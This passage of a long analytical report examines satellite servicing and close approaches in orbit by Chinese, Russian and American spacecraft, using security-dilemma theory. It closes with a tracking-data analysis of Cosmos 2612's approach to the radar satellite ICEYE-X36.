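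The next Chinese case was harder to interpret. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that China launched Shijian-25 (SJ-25) on 7 January 2025 and said publicly that it was for refuelling missions. In June, SJ-25 and SJ-21 made several close approaches. On 14 June, the Swiss firm s2a systems sometimes could not tell them apart, according to *2 Chinese spacecraft just met up 22,000 miles above Earth* (2025). Another tracking company, Slingshot Aerospace, called its data "inconclusive" on whether the satellites had docked.

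On 2 July the two satellites again appeared as a single point of light. COMSPOC, as quoted in China in Space's *Shijian-25 Is Likely Refueling Shijian-21*, read this as "suggesting docking or sustained close proximity". COMSPOC also believed it saw the pair make a small manoeuvre together the next day. That is better evidence of docking than the single point of light, because two separate satellites would have had to match their burns closely.

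By 29 November, s2a could see two satellites again, according to ISS Tracker's *Chinas Shijian spacecraft separate after pioneering geosynchronous orbit refueling tests* (2025). They came within 2 km of each other seven or eight times in the first half of January 2026 and then drifted apart. China in Space's *Shijian-25 and Shijian-21 Are Going Their Separate Ways in Geostationary Space* (2026) says it is safe to assume that refuelling took place, but acknowledges that China had not confirmed it. That is slightly too confident, because telescopes cannot show propellant moving between tanks, though months of close contact and SJ-25's announced purpose make refuelling the best explanation. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) more cautiously calls the operation a "likely" refuelling experiment.

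Official confirmation can come very late. The Russian newspaper article *Космическая бензоколонка* (Российская газета, 2026) reports that China refuelled a BeiDou navigation satellite in high orbit in February 2025. The details emerged only in September 2026.

While SJ-25 and SJ-21 were meeting in June 2025, two American surveillance satellites, USA 270 and USA 271, were stationed to the east and west of them, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Chinese Shijian-25 and -21 Satellites Execute Close GEO Rendezvous for Refueling Test* (2025). The Space Force later said in a fact sheet that several Shijian satellites had made unusual, large and rapid manoeuvres with possible military applications. This is true, but it does little to establish their purpose. Samson's *Chinese Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Fact Sheet* (2026) finds no strong public evidence tying these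 programmes to confirmed tests of co-orbital weapons, which manoeuvre near a target in orbit before attacking. She thinks inspection, servicing, logistics and military surveillance of other satellites fit the record better.

### How good a weapon would a servicer make?

A servicer would be a slow weapon. Alver and colleagues estimate that a servicing operation takes 4 to 14 hours from the first manoeuvre towards the target, or about seven on average, assuming the servicer is already waiting in a holding orbit. Counting from launch, MEV-1 took more than three months to dock. Even when the servicer starts from a holding orbit, the target's operator has hours to notice the approach, provided that someone is tracking the servicer.

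Propellant limits which satellites a servicer can reach. In November 2025 the orbits of SJ-21 and SJ-25 were tilted 4.6 degrees relative to GEO. Before docking with an ordinary GEO satellite, either would have had to remove the tilt, which takes about 250 m/s of delta-v, roughly fifty times what Luch used to reach Athena-Fidus. Ramming a satellite would not require removing the tilt, because a tilted orbit crosses the plane of the equator twice a day, but it would sacrifice the servicer and scatter debris.

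Armed forces have quicker ways to attack a satellite. A missile can reach one in LEO within minutes. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites this way in 2007, and Russia destroyed a defunct Soviet satellite in 2021. But these strikes create debris. Secure World Foundation counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests, 2,773 of them still in orbit. Jamming and cyberattacks don't create debris. According to CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), Russia, Iran and others have used jamming and spoofing (broadcasting false signals) at scale, and the Space Force says Russia has used cyberattacks on commercial space systems in its war against Ukraine. Secure World Foundation finds that armed forces are using only non-destructive means against space systems in current wars.

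A servicer could also disable a satellite without breaking it up, and could sometimes reverse the effect by uncovering a sensor or moving the satellite back. This might appeal to a state that fears escalation. The Center for Global Security Research (2025), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argues that China is increasingly interested in "soft-kill" weapons because they threaten American satellites with less risk of escalation. But jamming offers the same benefits and doesn't require a spacecraft to make a long approach to its target.

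The best targets for a hostile servicer would therefore be a few valuable satellites that resist jamming. The Mitchell Institute's *Sustainment in Orbit* (2026) says that for missile warning and protected communications satellites in GEO, planning to replace losses is no longer enough. A servicer can attack only one satellite at a time, but that matters less when there are only a few targets. The Mitchell Institute uses the point about replacement to argue for servicing these satellites, which would give a servicer considerable military value without harming anyone.

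Experts disagree about how easily an attacker could deny responsibility. Those interviewed by Alver and colleagues thought an attacker could hardly avoid identification, because observers can track a servicer from launch and know who owns it. Carter calls attribution "the tricky part" of space warfare. He notes that a pilot can see the markings on an intruding aircraft, but in orbit it is much harder to identify the intruder and then convince other countries, and the proof may expose intelligence sources. The interviewed experts are probably right about ownership in GEO, at least for a satellite under regular observation. The owner could more easily deny a hostile purpose by blaming a malfunction like DART's.

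The experts Alver and colleagues interviewed all considered a servicer a very unattractive choice for an attack. The researchers also asked them to score, from 1 to 5, how realistic misuse was at each stage of a mission and how much harm it would do. The experts saw little value in estimating the probability of such unlikely events, so the researchers never made their planned chart of risk against harm, and the study offers reasoned opinion rather than measured risk. Some experts said the international situation would have to change drastically before probabilities were worth discussing. Since then, Russia has invaded Ukraine and, according to the Space Force, told international regulators that European satellites aiding Ukraine's military are "legitimate targets".

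Most of the experts did accept the danger that a state could secretly use a private servicing mission for surveillance or targeting. Alver and colleagues add that countries with little space industry might assume that foreign servicing companies act for their governments. In both cases, a servicer could cause a crisis without attacking anything.

The experts' main argument, that better weapons are available, has held up well. The Space Force counts probable Russian prototypes of orbital weapons in five separate years since 2017. *China just tested a mysterious satellite-smashing weapon in Earth orbit* (Wall, 2026) describes a Reuters report that China tested a new space weapon high above the Earth in October 2026, although few details are public. States that want such weapons seem willing to build purpose-built ones. This is only partly reassuring, because a state could build a weapon and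 call it a servicer. That case matters most to an observer watching an unfamiliar spacecraft approach, but Alver and colleagues set it aside because using a weapon as intended is not misuse.

### Judging the design or the behaviour

RAND, an American research institute, recommends that governments and companies stop trying to sort space systems by type. *Navigating Duality in Space* (McClintock, Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a literature review and three workshops, advises them to assume that every space system is dual-use and to base any rules on observable behaviour and its effects. Rules could also consider intent, the user's identity and technical design, but only when someone can establish them definitively. The literature review, published separately as *Exploring Duality in Space* (Langeland, Agachi and colleagues, 2026), found that some countries are deliberately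 ambiguous in how they manage dual-use systems, which is a good reason not to rely on official labels.

The advice would avoid an endless argument over whether a robotic arm is a weapon. It also gives a sensible answer for MEV-1 and SJ-21, since each moved a satellite whose owner wanted it moved, and neither is known to have harmed anyone. But the effects of an approach become clear only once it is over, and an operator with an unfamiliar spacecraft 10 km from its satellite has to decide what to do before then.

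Design can help with that decision, because some choices narrow what a servicer can do. Alver and colleagues report the view that spacecraft built for benign close operations would make poor weapons. The Mission Extension Vehicles partly support this view, because their docking mechanism has to fit into an apogee thruster, and a satellite that climbed to GEO on electric engines may not have one. A refuelling nozzle likewise needs a matching valve. According to Mühlenbrock, the Space Force is developing programmes to add fuelling ports to satellites, and Lockheed Martin has proposed a standard docking port. A servicer that could grip only such ports could not tow a satellite that lacked one.

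Commercial pressure favours more versatile machines, because most satellites already in orbit have no such ports. According to Alver and colleagues, several government programmes set out to handle uncooperative targets because a servicer that can manage those can handle cooperative ones more easily. One of these programmes, Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites, developed the arms that the Mission Robotic Vehicle now carries. Even a servicer with a very specialised grip could photograph a satellite, listen to it or ram it.

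A restrictive design reassures other states only if they know about it. Intelsat published MEV-1's docking method, and its customers could see that the serviced satellite returned to service. Theiring says that SJ-21 has a robotic arm, but tracking data cannot show what the arm can grip. Unless a treaty let inspectors examine the hardware before launch, other states would have to rely on the builder's description or their own intelligence.

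## How have states read one another's close approaches?

A state that cannot tell why a foreign spacecraft is approaching has to guess. Political scientists began studying how such guesses go wrong long before anyone serviced a satellite. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from the fact that no world government protects states from one another. Each state protects itself, and many of the steps it takes make others less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma, and it can leave two states armed and hostile even if neither wanted to attack. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies.

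### When suspicion feeds on itself

According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether an observer can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. He calls a world "doubly dangerous" when attack is easier and the postures look the same. Peaceful states then buy the same weapons as aggressors, and in a crisis they have reason to strike first. If defence is easier, states can risk waiting, even when the postures look alike. If the postures look different, peaceful states can recognise one another, and an aggressor gives warning by acquiring offensive weapons.

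Jervis counts a weapon as purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out of a state's territory but cannot enter the enemy's. Forts and fixed guns meet this test, but more mobile weapons are harder to classify. The test does not work in orbit, where there is no territory to hold and a satellite guarding another must be able to move towards an intruder. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought it was hopeless to separate offensive from defensive weapons, because a weapon's character depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis disagrees in general, but Madariaga's remark fits servicing satellites fairly well.

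Experts disagree about whether attack is easier than defence in space. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls the common belief that it is a misperception that leads states to dismiss workable ways of reassuring one another. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that better weapons, tracking and in-orbit logistics favour the attacker. For slow approaches, the answer probably depends on the target. An operator who is tracking an approaching servicer has hours to react, but a country with only a few missile warning satellites has a lot to lose by waiting. Jervis likewise argues that states that can survive being cheated can be relaxed about ambiguous signs.

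Suspicion is sometimes justified. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001), Jervis stresses that the security dilemma applies only if both sides would settle for mutual security. If one side is an aggressor, reassuring it is dangerous. He adds that behaviour alone rarely shows whether a state is an aggressor, since fear and ambition can produce the same hostile act. Western leaders took North Korea's attack on South Korea in 1950 as proof that Stalin would run high risks to expand. Archival evidence later indicated that he approved the attack only because he was convinced the United States would not resist. No government has opened its archives on the satellite approaches described below.

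### American inspectors in geostationary orbit

The United States runs the best-known inspection programme, the Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program (GSSAP). Its satellites drift along the geostationary belt and observe other satellites at close range. The US Air Force disclosed the programme in February 2014, a few months before the first launch, and described it as surveillance. Samson and Brett count more than 20 close approaches, including some to Chinese and Russian satellites, at distances as small as 10 to 15 km. A pass can be brief, since a satellite drifting at half a degree a day stays within 50 km of its target for about six and a half hours unless it stops.

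American spacecraft have approached Chinese satellites, often without notice from the United States, and several of those satellites could themselves carry out inspections. In early 2022 the tracking firm COMSPOC watched the GSSAP satellite USA 270 approach two newly launched Chinese satellites, Shiyan-12-01 and Shiyan-12-02. The Chinese satellites moved off in opposite directions, and one moved to where it could observe USA 270 in sunlight. Each side was apparently trying to inspect the other. In June 2025, USA 270 and another GSSAP satellite, USA 271, were stationed on either side of SJ-21 and SJ-25.

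Other American missions were more secretive. Samson and Brett list Prowler, an unacknowledged stealth satellite that allegedly approached Russian satellites in GEO in the 1990s. They also report that several American satellites, including one called PAN, are believed to have collected signals by shadowing commercial or military satellites. They find no evidence that any American approach damaged or disabled its target.

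In September 2025 an American satellite approached a British one in GEO in the two countries' first joint operation of this kind. Both governments announced it as a demonstration of allied cooperation but did not mention that China's Shiyan-12-01 was passing about 83 km below, which Reuters learned from Slingshot Aerospace and reported in *US, China arm for space warfare* (The Straits Times, 2026). Three specialists with military backgrounds told Reuters that the operation looked like a signal to Beijing. Neither the American nor the British government would comment on the Chinese satellite. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the details, which gives no indication that Beijing took the operation as a signal.

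### Russia's Luch satellites and Cosmos 2542

Russia launched the first Luch satellite, also known as Olymp, in September 2014. From April 2015 it spent about five months between two commercial communications satellites, Intelsat 7 and Intelsat 901, sometimes coming within about 10 km of them. An Intelsat executive said this was not normal behaviour, and the company could not get an explanation from the Russian operators. Luch never touched Intelsat 901, which the servicing spacecraft MEV-1 later docked with at Intelsat's invitation.

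France reacted more strongly to Luch's stay beside Athena-Fidus, which carries French and Italian military communications. In September 2018 the defence minister, Florence Parly, publicly accused Russia of trying to intercept Athena-Fidus's signals and called this espionage. Russia had named Luch after a family of civilian relay satellites and published little else about its purpose. Russia launched a second Luch in 2023, and in September 2025 Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said that two Russian satellites were following Intelsat satellites used by the German armed forces.

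The suspicion of eavesdropping is well founded, because Luch satellites keep parking beside other countries' communications satellites, which eavesdropping requires and relaying data does not. Anything beyond that is harder to establish. The Ukrainian news site Focus (2026), in *Российская угроза на орбите*, reports that experts do not rule out preparation for an attack. That is possible, since a satellite that has held position near a target could do so again in wartime. But after more than ten years of such approaches, there is no public evidence that a Luch satellite has damaged or jammed another satellite.

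In November 2019 Russia launched Cosmos 2542 into nearly the same orbital plane as USA 245, an American spy satellite in low Earth orbit. Cosmos 2542 released a smaller satellite, Cosmos 2543, the following month. In late January 2020 Cosmos 2542 adjusted its orbit so that it could keep USA 245 in view for long periods, and amateur observers noticed within days. General John Raymond, then head of the US Space Force, told *Time* magazine that the Russian satellites had come within about 100 miles (160 km) and called their behaviour "unusual and disturbing". Russia's defence ministry had described the experiment as a way to check the condition of Russian satellites, which does not explain why Cosmos 2542 moved to keep an American one in view.

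At 160 km, Cosmos 2542 was more than ten times as far from its target as Luch sometimes was. It could have photographed USA 245 from there but not grabbed it. In July 2020, Cosmos 2543 released an object at high speed near another Russian satellite, and US Space Command called this a test of an anti-satellite weapon. Russia again said that it was inspecting its own satellite. Albon (2025), in *China demonstrated ‘satellite dogfighting,’ Space Force general says*, reports that American generals still cite the "nesting doll" satellites as a threat. Samson, more cautiously, writes that none of Russia's recent approach programmes is thought to involve testing or deploying co-orbital weapons, though suspicions surround several events. The July 2020 release is the best reason for those suspicions, because an inspection satellite has little need to fire anything at high speed.

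### China's formation flying and its spaceplane

In March 2025 General Michael Guetlein, then the Space Force's second-in-command, said commercial sensors had tracked five objects manoeuvring "in and out and around each other". "That's what we call dogfighting in space," he added. According to Albon, a spokesperson later said the manoeuvres took place in low Earth orbit in 2024 and involved three Shiyan-24C and two Shijian-605 satellites. Neither official gave distances or a duration. China calls these satellites experimental, and the names Shiyan and Shijian mean roughly "experiment" and "practice".

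Samson writes that "dogfighting" is not technically accurate, and orbital mechanics supports this. A fighter pilot turns within seconds by pushing against the air. A satellite cannot do this, so even a slight turn uses a lot of propellant, and after a small burn it takes much of an orbit to reach its new position. All five satellites also belonged to China and were apparently cooperating. Guetlein's underlying claim, that China was practising tactics for use between satellites, may still be right. But the same manoeuvres would also be good practice for inspection or servicing, and the information the Space Force released is not enough to tell which purpose China had in mind.

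In June 2026 an uncrewed Chinese spaceplane released a small satellite in low Earth orbit. According to The Straits Times, the tracking firm LeoLabs found that the small satellite looped around another Chinese satellite and then headed back towards the spaceplane. LeoLabs' published account gives no distance or duration for the loop. When asked about the spaceplane, China's foreign ministry said it had no information. The state news agency Xinhua has described the craft as an experimental vehicle for the peaceful use of space.

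A small satellite that leaves its carrier, circles an object and returns could be a reusable inspector, or it could be practising for a hostile approach. Everett Dolman, a former professor at the US Air Force's Air War College, was speaking of spaceplanes in general when he told Reuters that they could look like "space fighters" to an opponent. The United States and China both fly spaceplanes, and the US Space Force describes its craft's work as tests and experiments, which is almost exactly how China describes its own.

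### American exercises in 2026

The United States also practises approaches between its own satellites. In mid-2026, one private spacecraft intercepted another in the Space Force's Victus Haze mission. Dinner (2026), in *1 private spacecraft intercepts another on Space Force's groundbreaking 'Victus Haze' mission*, calls this the service's first "tactical intercept" of an orbital target. True Anomaly, which built one of the two spacecraft, described a "space-to-space pursuit", according to Jewett (2026), in *True Anomaly Details ‘Space Pursuit’ in Victus Haze Mission*. Like the Chinese manoeuvres of 2024, this was a rehearsal in which one side controlled every participant.

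In the first week of September 2026, US Space Command held Apollo Maneuvers, its first exercise with real spacecraft. The command's *Live-fly exercise advances maneuver warfare concepts* lists coordinated manoeuvres in low, medium and geosynchronous orbits and includes satellite servicing among the exercise's subjects. It does not name the spacecraft or give the distances of their closest approaches. The commander, General Stephen Whiting, said that a satellite in a predictable orbit is an easy target. Frequent manoeuvres use more propellant, so an exercise in manoeuvre warfare would also produce requirements for refuelling.

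Chinese state media reacted within days. Xinhua (2026), in *从太空实飞演习看美国太空军事化战略*, warned of a "security dilemma", in which other states strengthen their counterspace capabilities for the same reason the United States gives, and the United States then treats those capabilities as a new threat. This is a fair summary of Jervis, but Xinhua did not apply it to China's own satellites. The broadcaster CCTV (2026) went further in *外媒：“星球大战”已拉开帷幕*, where its commentator Wei Dongxu said that Space Command had played down the exercise's offensive character and was practising how to monitor and destroy other countries' satellites with its spaceplane and "killer satellites".

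Whiting spoke openly of "warfighting advantage". But nothing in the American announcement describes practising the destruction of satellites, and Wei gave no evidence beyond his own reading of it. Like Guetlein the year before, Wei saw a rival's spacecraft manoeuvring together and concluded that the rival was rehearsing for combat.

### Do states use kinder words for their own approaches?

Russia says it inspects its own satellites, China says it runs experiments, and the United States says it conducts surveillance to keep space safe. Each uses harsher words for similar behaviour by the others. The most similar cases are Russia's Luch and the United States' PAN. If outside analysts are right about PAN, both countries parked satellites beside commercial ones to collect signals, but only Russia drew a public accusation of espionage from a minister of a US ally.

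Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess, who was involved in the British-American operation, said in an interview quoted by The Straits Times that getting close to another spacecraft could help check whether an ally's satellite was working properly. It could also show whether an adversary was "doing something it shouldn't". Russian or Chinese officers could justify their inspections of American satellites in the same words.

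American practice does not completely fit the pattern. The United States now uses combat terms for its own activities, and Tingley (2026), in *US military practices orbital dogfighting in 1st-ever 'live fly' exercise in space*, applied Guetlein's word, "dogfighting", to the American exercise. The objection to the word is just as strong in that case. The United States is also not consistently more open. According to Samson, Russia and China have publicly acknowledged most of their missions but given few details, while most American missions remain secretive and a few are wholly unacknowledged.

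Timing explains some of the double standard. The Space Review's *Dancing in the dark redux* reports that the United States opposed any agreement that might restrict it in the early 2000s, when it was far ahead in these techniques. The article makes a strong case that Russian and Chinese approaches were partly a reaction to earlier American programmes. That would fit the security dilemma well, but the argument relies on the order of events, and Russia and China may have wanted inspection satellites anyway.

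### Misreadings, proven and alleged

To prove that someone misread an approach, an analyst needs to know both what the observer believed and what the spacecraft was doing. One case nearly meets that standard, though it involved the press rather than a government. In January 2012 a British magazine suggested that the American spaceplane, the X-37B, was spying on China's Tiangong-1 space station. The two flew at similar heights, but independent analysts used public tracking data to show that their orbital planes crossed at a steep angle, so they would have passed each other far too fast for a useful inspection. The Space Review cites the debunking of such X-37B rumours as a benefit of public data.

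The other cases are less clear. Guetlein used a poor word for the Chinese manoeuvres, but nobody has shown that he was wrong about their purpose. Wei's account of Apollo Maneuvers and the American description of the 2020 Russian release as a weapons test are both allegations, although the American one has better physical evidence. France's accusation against Luch is probably correct. A Chinese analyst who suspects GSSAP of spying on Chinese satellites is certainly correct, because the programme's declared purpose is to watch other satellites.

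The public record contains more cases of well-founded suspicion than of proven error. Errors may be more common than the record shows, because governments seldom publish what they believed during an encounter and have little reason to admit they were wrong. Still, states have repeatedly been right that a visiting satellite came to look or listen, which suggests that spying should be expected. It remains unclear whether some visitors are also preparing to attack.

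A misreading would be most dangerous near satellites that watch for nuclear missiles. The Space Review's *The ghost in the orbit* discusses GHOST-R, a planned successor to GSSAP that private companies would operate for up to three years before handing it to the government. The article warns that a rival could mistake a commercial inspector's approach to such a satellite for the first step in a nuclear strike. The danger is plausible, because an attacker would have reason to blind the other side's warning system first. But the article describes a scenario and cites no case of this happening.

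### Has an approach ever caused escalation?

As far as is publicly known, neither side has fired on, jammed or rammed the other's spacecraft in response to a close approach. The strongest reactions in orbit were evasive, as when the two Shiyan-12 satellites moved away from USA 270. Governments and companies also complained. Jamming could have been kept secret, since much of what happens in orbit is classified, but a destructive attack would have left debris that many countries could track.

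There is better evidence for a slower kind of escalation, in which one side's activity prompts the other to arm. In July 2019, ten months after accusing Russia of spying with Luch, Parly announced that France would develop small patrol satellites and lasers to protect its own satellites. France had other reasons to invest in space defence, but the government used the Luch incident to explain the policy. *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities on Strategic Stability* (Gallagher and Sankaran, 2023) argues that new space technology is most destabilising when countries react to what they think others might do. The French programme looks like an example, although it may also have been a sensible precaution.

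In October 2026, two weeks after Cosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36, Astroscale proposed a commercial fleet of bodyguard satellites. Pultarova (2026) reports in *Astroscale proposes fleet of 'bodyguard' spacecraft to protect satellites from orbital attacks* that they would use technology developed for removing debris and repairing satellites. According to Focus, Alex Godfrey, who leads the company's defence business, said it could build one in under three years. Astroscale has a commercial interest in the idea, but it also has relevant experience from ADRAS-J.

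Governments and other companies are moving in the same direction:

- Britain launched its first squadron dedicated to protecting satellites in September 2026, before the ICEYE incident, as Holmes (2026) reports in *U.K. Launches Dedicated Squadron to Protect Space Assets*.
- The British defence ministry has given Astroscale a £15 million contract linked to countering threats in orbit, according to Parsonson (2026), in *UK MOD Awards £15 Million Orbital Warfare Project to Astroscale*.
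- The British start-up Shield Space wants to build swarms of up to 100 small autonomous satellites armed with lasers, for less than £100 million, Piesing (2026) writes in *Drone warfare in space*.
- PAVE Space plans to demonstrate IBEX, a highly manoeuvrable craft for commercial and military payloads, which Gorman (2026), in *European Bodyguard Sats are Closer Thank You Think*, presents as a step towards European bodyguards.

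These projects could make the dilemma worse. A bodyguard satellite that can reach an intruder can also reach a harmless satellite, and a rival tracking it cannot tell which it has been sent to approach. The projects also make servicing harder to distinguish from defence. If Astroscale flies bodyguards for European armed forces, Russia will have more reason to distrust the company's next debris remover, even if Astroscale describes that spacecraft truthfully.

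Reassuring a rival is hard under these conditions. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can safely reveal peaceful motives only when offence and defence look different and neither has the advantage. Limiting range may be one way to make them look different. Jervis notes that warships with a very short range are useful only for defending a coast. A bodyguard satellite with very little propellant would be the equivalent in orbit.

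Limiting a bodyguard satellite's propellant could work in LEO but hardly at all in GEO. A bodyguard in LEO with 50 m/s of delta-v could tilt its orbit by only about a third of a degree, so it could not quickly reach satellites in other orbital planes. In GEO, an ordinary satellite uses roughly 50 m/s in a year to hold its position. Luch's move to Athena-Fidus used about a tenth of that, so a bodyguard with a year's propellant could make about ten such trips. Even in LEO, a rival would have to trust the owner's account of how much propellant the satellite carried.

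## What can an orbital track reveal about purpose?

An analyst can usually work out from a series of published orbits when a satellite fired its engine and roughly how much delta-v it used, but can only infer why its operator ordered the burn. The approach of Cosmos 2612 to ICEYE-X36 is a good case for testing such inferences because both satellites' orbits are public, several analysts made their claims months before the approach, and Buitrago Montenegro later checked the main claims against the tracking data.

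### Russian satellites change planes

ICEYE, founded in Finland in 2014, operates the world's largest fleet of synthetic aperture radar satellites. These send radio pulses to the ground and build images from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. In 2022 a charity paid for Ukraine's armed forces to have full access to one of them, and in January 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry signed an agreement for wider access to the fleet. ICEYE has not said which satellites serve Ukraine. Meduza's *Four Russian military satellites came within 13 kilometers of a radar satellite* reports that ICEYE-X36 has served Ukraine since 2022, but X36 did not launch until March 2024. It may have taken over the work later. ICEYE's American branch owns X36, which weighs only about 90 kg.

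Russia launched six military satellites on one rocket on 16 April 2026 and said only that spacecraft for its defence ministry had reached orbit. Each weighs about 600 kg, according to *Russian Satellites Appear to Be Stalking a Spacecraft Aiding Ukraine* (Pultarova and Lorimore, 2026). Cosmos 2609 entered a separate orbit, while the other five, Cosmos 2610 to 2614, started at an altitude of about 547 km in a plane tilted 97 degrees to the equator. In mid-May, several of the five fired their engines and increased the tilt by almost a degree, which brought them into nearly the same plane as X36. For Cosmos 2612, the change took about 117 m/s of delta-v, which could instead have raised its orbit by more than 200 km.

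### Preparation or coincidence?

The space intelligence company Integrity ISR drew attention to the manoeuvres on 22 May. Its senior vice president, Greg Gillinger, said that satellites rarely use so much propellant to change orbital planes and that X36 was the nearest other satellite in the new plane. "My assumption is that you don't do this by accident," he told Pultarova and Lorimore. He was more cautious about the purpose, saying that the Russian satellites were not doing anything dangerous at that point and that their mission might be a simple inspection.

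Three experienced observers doubted that X36 was the target. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who catalogues space launches, told Meduza that many satellites use altitudes of 500 to 550 km. He said a satellite following X36 would keep a steady distance of at most a few hundred kilometres from it, and the Russian satellites did not. Marco Langbroek, who tracks spy satellites from the Netherlands, noted that ICEYE had more than 40 satellites, so a match with one of them could easily be chance. He wanted to see Russian satellites enter the orbital planes of other ICEYE satellites before he believed the match was deliberate. Bart Hendrickx, an independent researcher of Russia's space programme, asked why anyone would send five satellites to study one whose design was publicly known, and advised watching what they did next.

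One of the five, Cosmos 2614, passed X36 on 29 May. Gillinger put the smallest distance at 13 km and COMSPOC at 43 km. Neither distance shows whether the pass was deliberate, because satellites in nearly the same plane at slightly different heights drift past each other from time to time anyway. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation thought the plane match itself was new. Russian satellites had often entered the planes of American intelligence satellites, but she knew of no earlier case involving a commercial satellite in low Earth orbit.

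Juliana Suess took the match to be intentional in *Checkmate?*, a June commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. She thought Russia most likely wanted to interfere without force, by intercepting the data X36 sends to the ground or jamming the transmission so that Ukraine lost it for a while. According to Ukraine's defence ministry, 38 per cent of ICEYE's data contributed directly to strikes, so even a short loss would help Russia. Suess ranked intimidation second but thought it a poor explanation on its own, since Russia would hardly use up so much propellant on four new satellites just to frighten a company. She considered a physical attack possible but unlikely, because no state had ever destroyed another's satellite.

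This ranking is sensible, but it has a weak spot. Suess suggested that Russia might expect the United States not to react, partly because the satellite did not belong to an American entity, when in fact it did. More importantly, she was right that the Russian satellites could begin a close approach from their new orbits with relatively little warning.

It is unclear how ICEYE responded. The company declined to comment to Pultarova and Lorimore, and RUSI found no sign that X36 had moved. But ICEYE's chief executive, Rafał Modrzewski, told Reuters that the company had adjusted the satellite's orbit after the May approaches and that Russia had responded with new manoeuvres, according to Kommersant's *Западные наблюдатели заметили опасное сближение российского спутника с финским* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because a burn of just 0.1 m/s would change X36's height by about 180 m, which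 is hard to see in public data, yet shift the satellite some 26 km along its orbit within a day. Buitrago Montenegro lists no large manoeuvre by Cosmos 2612 between mid-May and the end of September, so if Russia did respond, it probably used another of its satellites.

### Two days beside ICEYE-X36

On 30 September Cosmos 2612 climbed from 541 to 588 km. A higher orbit is slower, so X36 began to gain on it and lapped it every six and a half days, even though the climb itself looks like a retreat. The satellites passed about 55 km apart on 5 October and again on 12 October. By the end of 12 October Cosmos 2612 had come back down to X36's altitude and was about 450 km behind it on almost exactly the same orbit, where it stayed for two days.

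The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, published a warning on 15 October. Li (2026), in *Could Russia Be Poised to Use an On-Orbit Weapon*, suggested that Russia might be betting on a weak Western response to an attack. On 15 October, Cosmos 2612 also dropped about 2.4 km below X36 and began catching up by about 340 km a day. On the afternoon of 16 October, it was within 5 km of X36.

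Observers who had doubted the link in May changed their minds. Hendrickx reported on 17 October that the gap was about 1.5 km and shrinking (David, 2026, *What’s Up With That Russian Spacecraft Closing in on Finland Radar Satellite?*). Langbroek estimated the gap at 1 to 2 km that evening. He wrote in SatTrackCam Leiden's *KOSMOS 2612 and ICEYE-X36* (2026) that he had been sceptical over the summer because the match between the orbital planes could have been accidental and had not led to frequent close approaches. Now he wondered whether he was watching the first real attack by one satellite on another.

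No attack followed, as far as anyone outside the two operators can tell. On 18 October Cosmos 2612 moved to a slightly higher orbit and fell behind X36. Two days later it was about 480 km behind, close to where it had waited before the approach.

In Meduza's *Russia is escalating its confrontation with the West in orbit* (2026), Hendrickx said he knew of no earlier encounter this close in low Earth orbit. In previous ones, the satellites had stayed at least several dozen kilometres apart. Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026) goes further and calls it the first known close rendezvous with a target that had not consented. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as close, since Luch sometimes came within about 10 km of Intelsat satellites in GEO.

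### Could the orbits have drifted together?

Buitrago Montenegro set out to test whether the approach was deliberate or the two satellites had simply coasted close to each other. To tell which, an analyst has to know how far a coasting satellite can stray from its predicted position, but TLEs come without a stated error.

The first step was therefore to measure the error. Buitrago Montenegro took an old TLE for each satellite, predicted where the satellite would be when a later TLE was issued, and compared the two positions. Repeating this over the months before September, and leaving out pairs with a manoeuvre between them, gave a typical range of error for each length of prediction. The errors of the two satellites were then combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which assumes that they are independent. For the position of one satellite relative to the other, 95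 per cent of errors should be smaller than:

- 0.44 km after six hours
- 1.3 km after one day
- 6.2 km after three days
- 38 km after a week
- 213 km after two weeks.

This method measures how well successive TLEs agree, so it would miss an error that all of them shared. But it is a standard approach, and a shared error of a kilometre or so would not affect the main result.

The second step was to estimate where the satellites would have gone without any burns. Buitrago Montenegro chose seven starting points between about 18 hours and ten days before the closest approach. From each one, a standard orbital model projected the paths of both satellites with no further burns. The model included air drag, which can pull satellites together or apart. Buitrago Montenegro rejected natural drift as an explanation if the predicted relative position differed from the observed one by more than three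 times the expected error. The factor of three was cautious, since the worst error among 5,087 pairs of TLEs with no manoeuvre between them was 2.25 times the 95 per cent limit.

The third step was to find out which satellite's burns had caused the encounter. The model let one satellite coast while the other followed its observed path, and then swapped them. If the encounter still happened when X36 coasted but not when Cosmos 2612 did, Cosmos 2612's burns had caused it.

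The last three columns of the table show the gap between the predicted and observed relative positions, divided by the expected error. Any value above 3 means the encounter required the burns left out of the model.

| Start of prediction (days before closest approach) | Separation if both had coasted (km) | Both coast | Only ICEYE-X36 coasts | Only Cosmos 2612 coasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
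| 1.48 | 3.97 | 1.75 | 0.39 | 2.52 |
| 2.08 | 659 | 194.6 | 0.17 | 367.1 |
| 3.21 | 345 | 46.1 | 0.14 | 96.4 |
| 5.33 | 342 | 15.9 | 0.38 | 31.9 |
| 7.33 | 1,564 | 35.7 | 0.26 | 65.2 |
| 10.35 | 1,646 | 16.7 | 1.23 | 28.8 |

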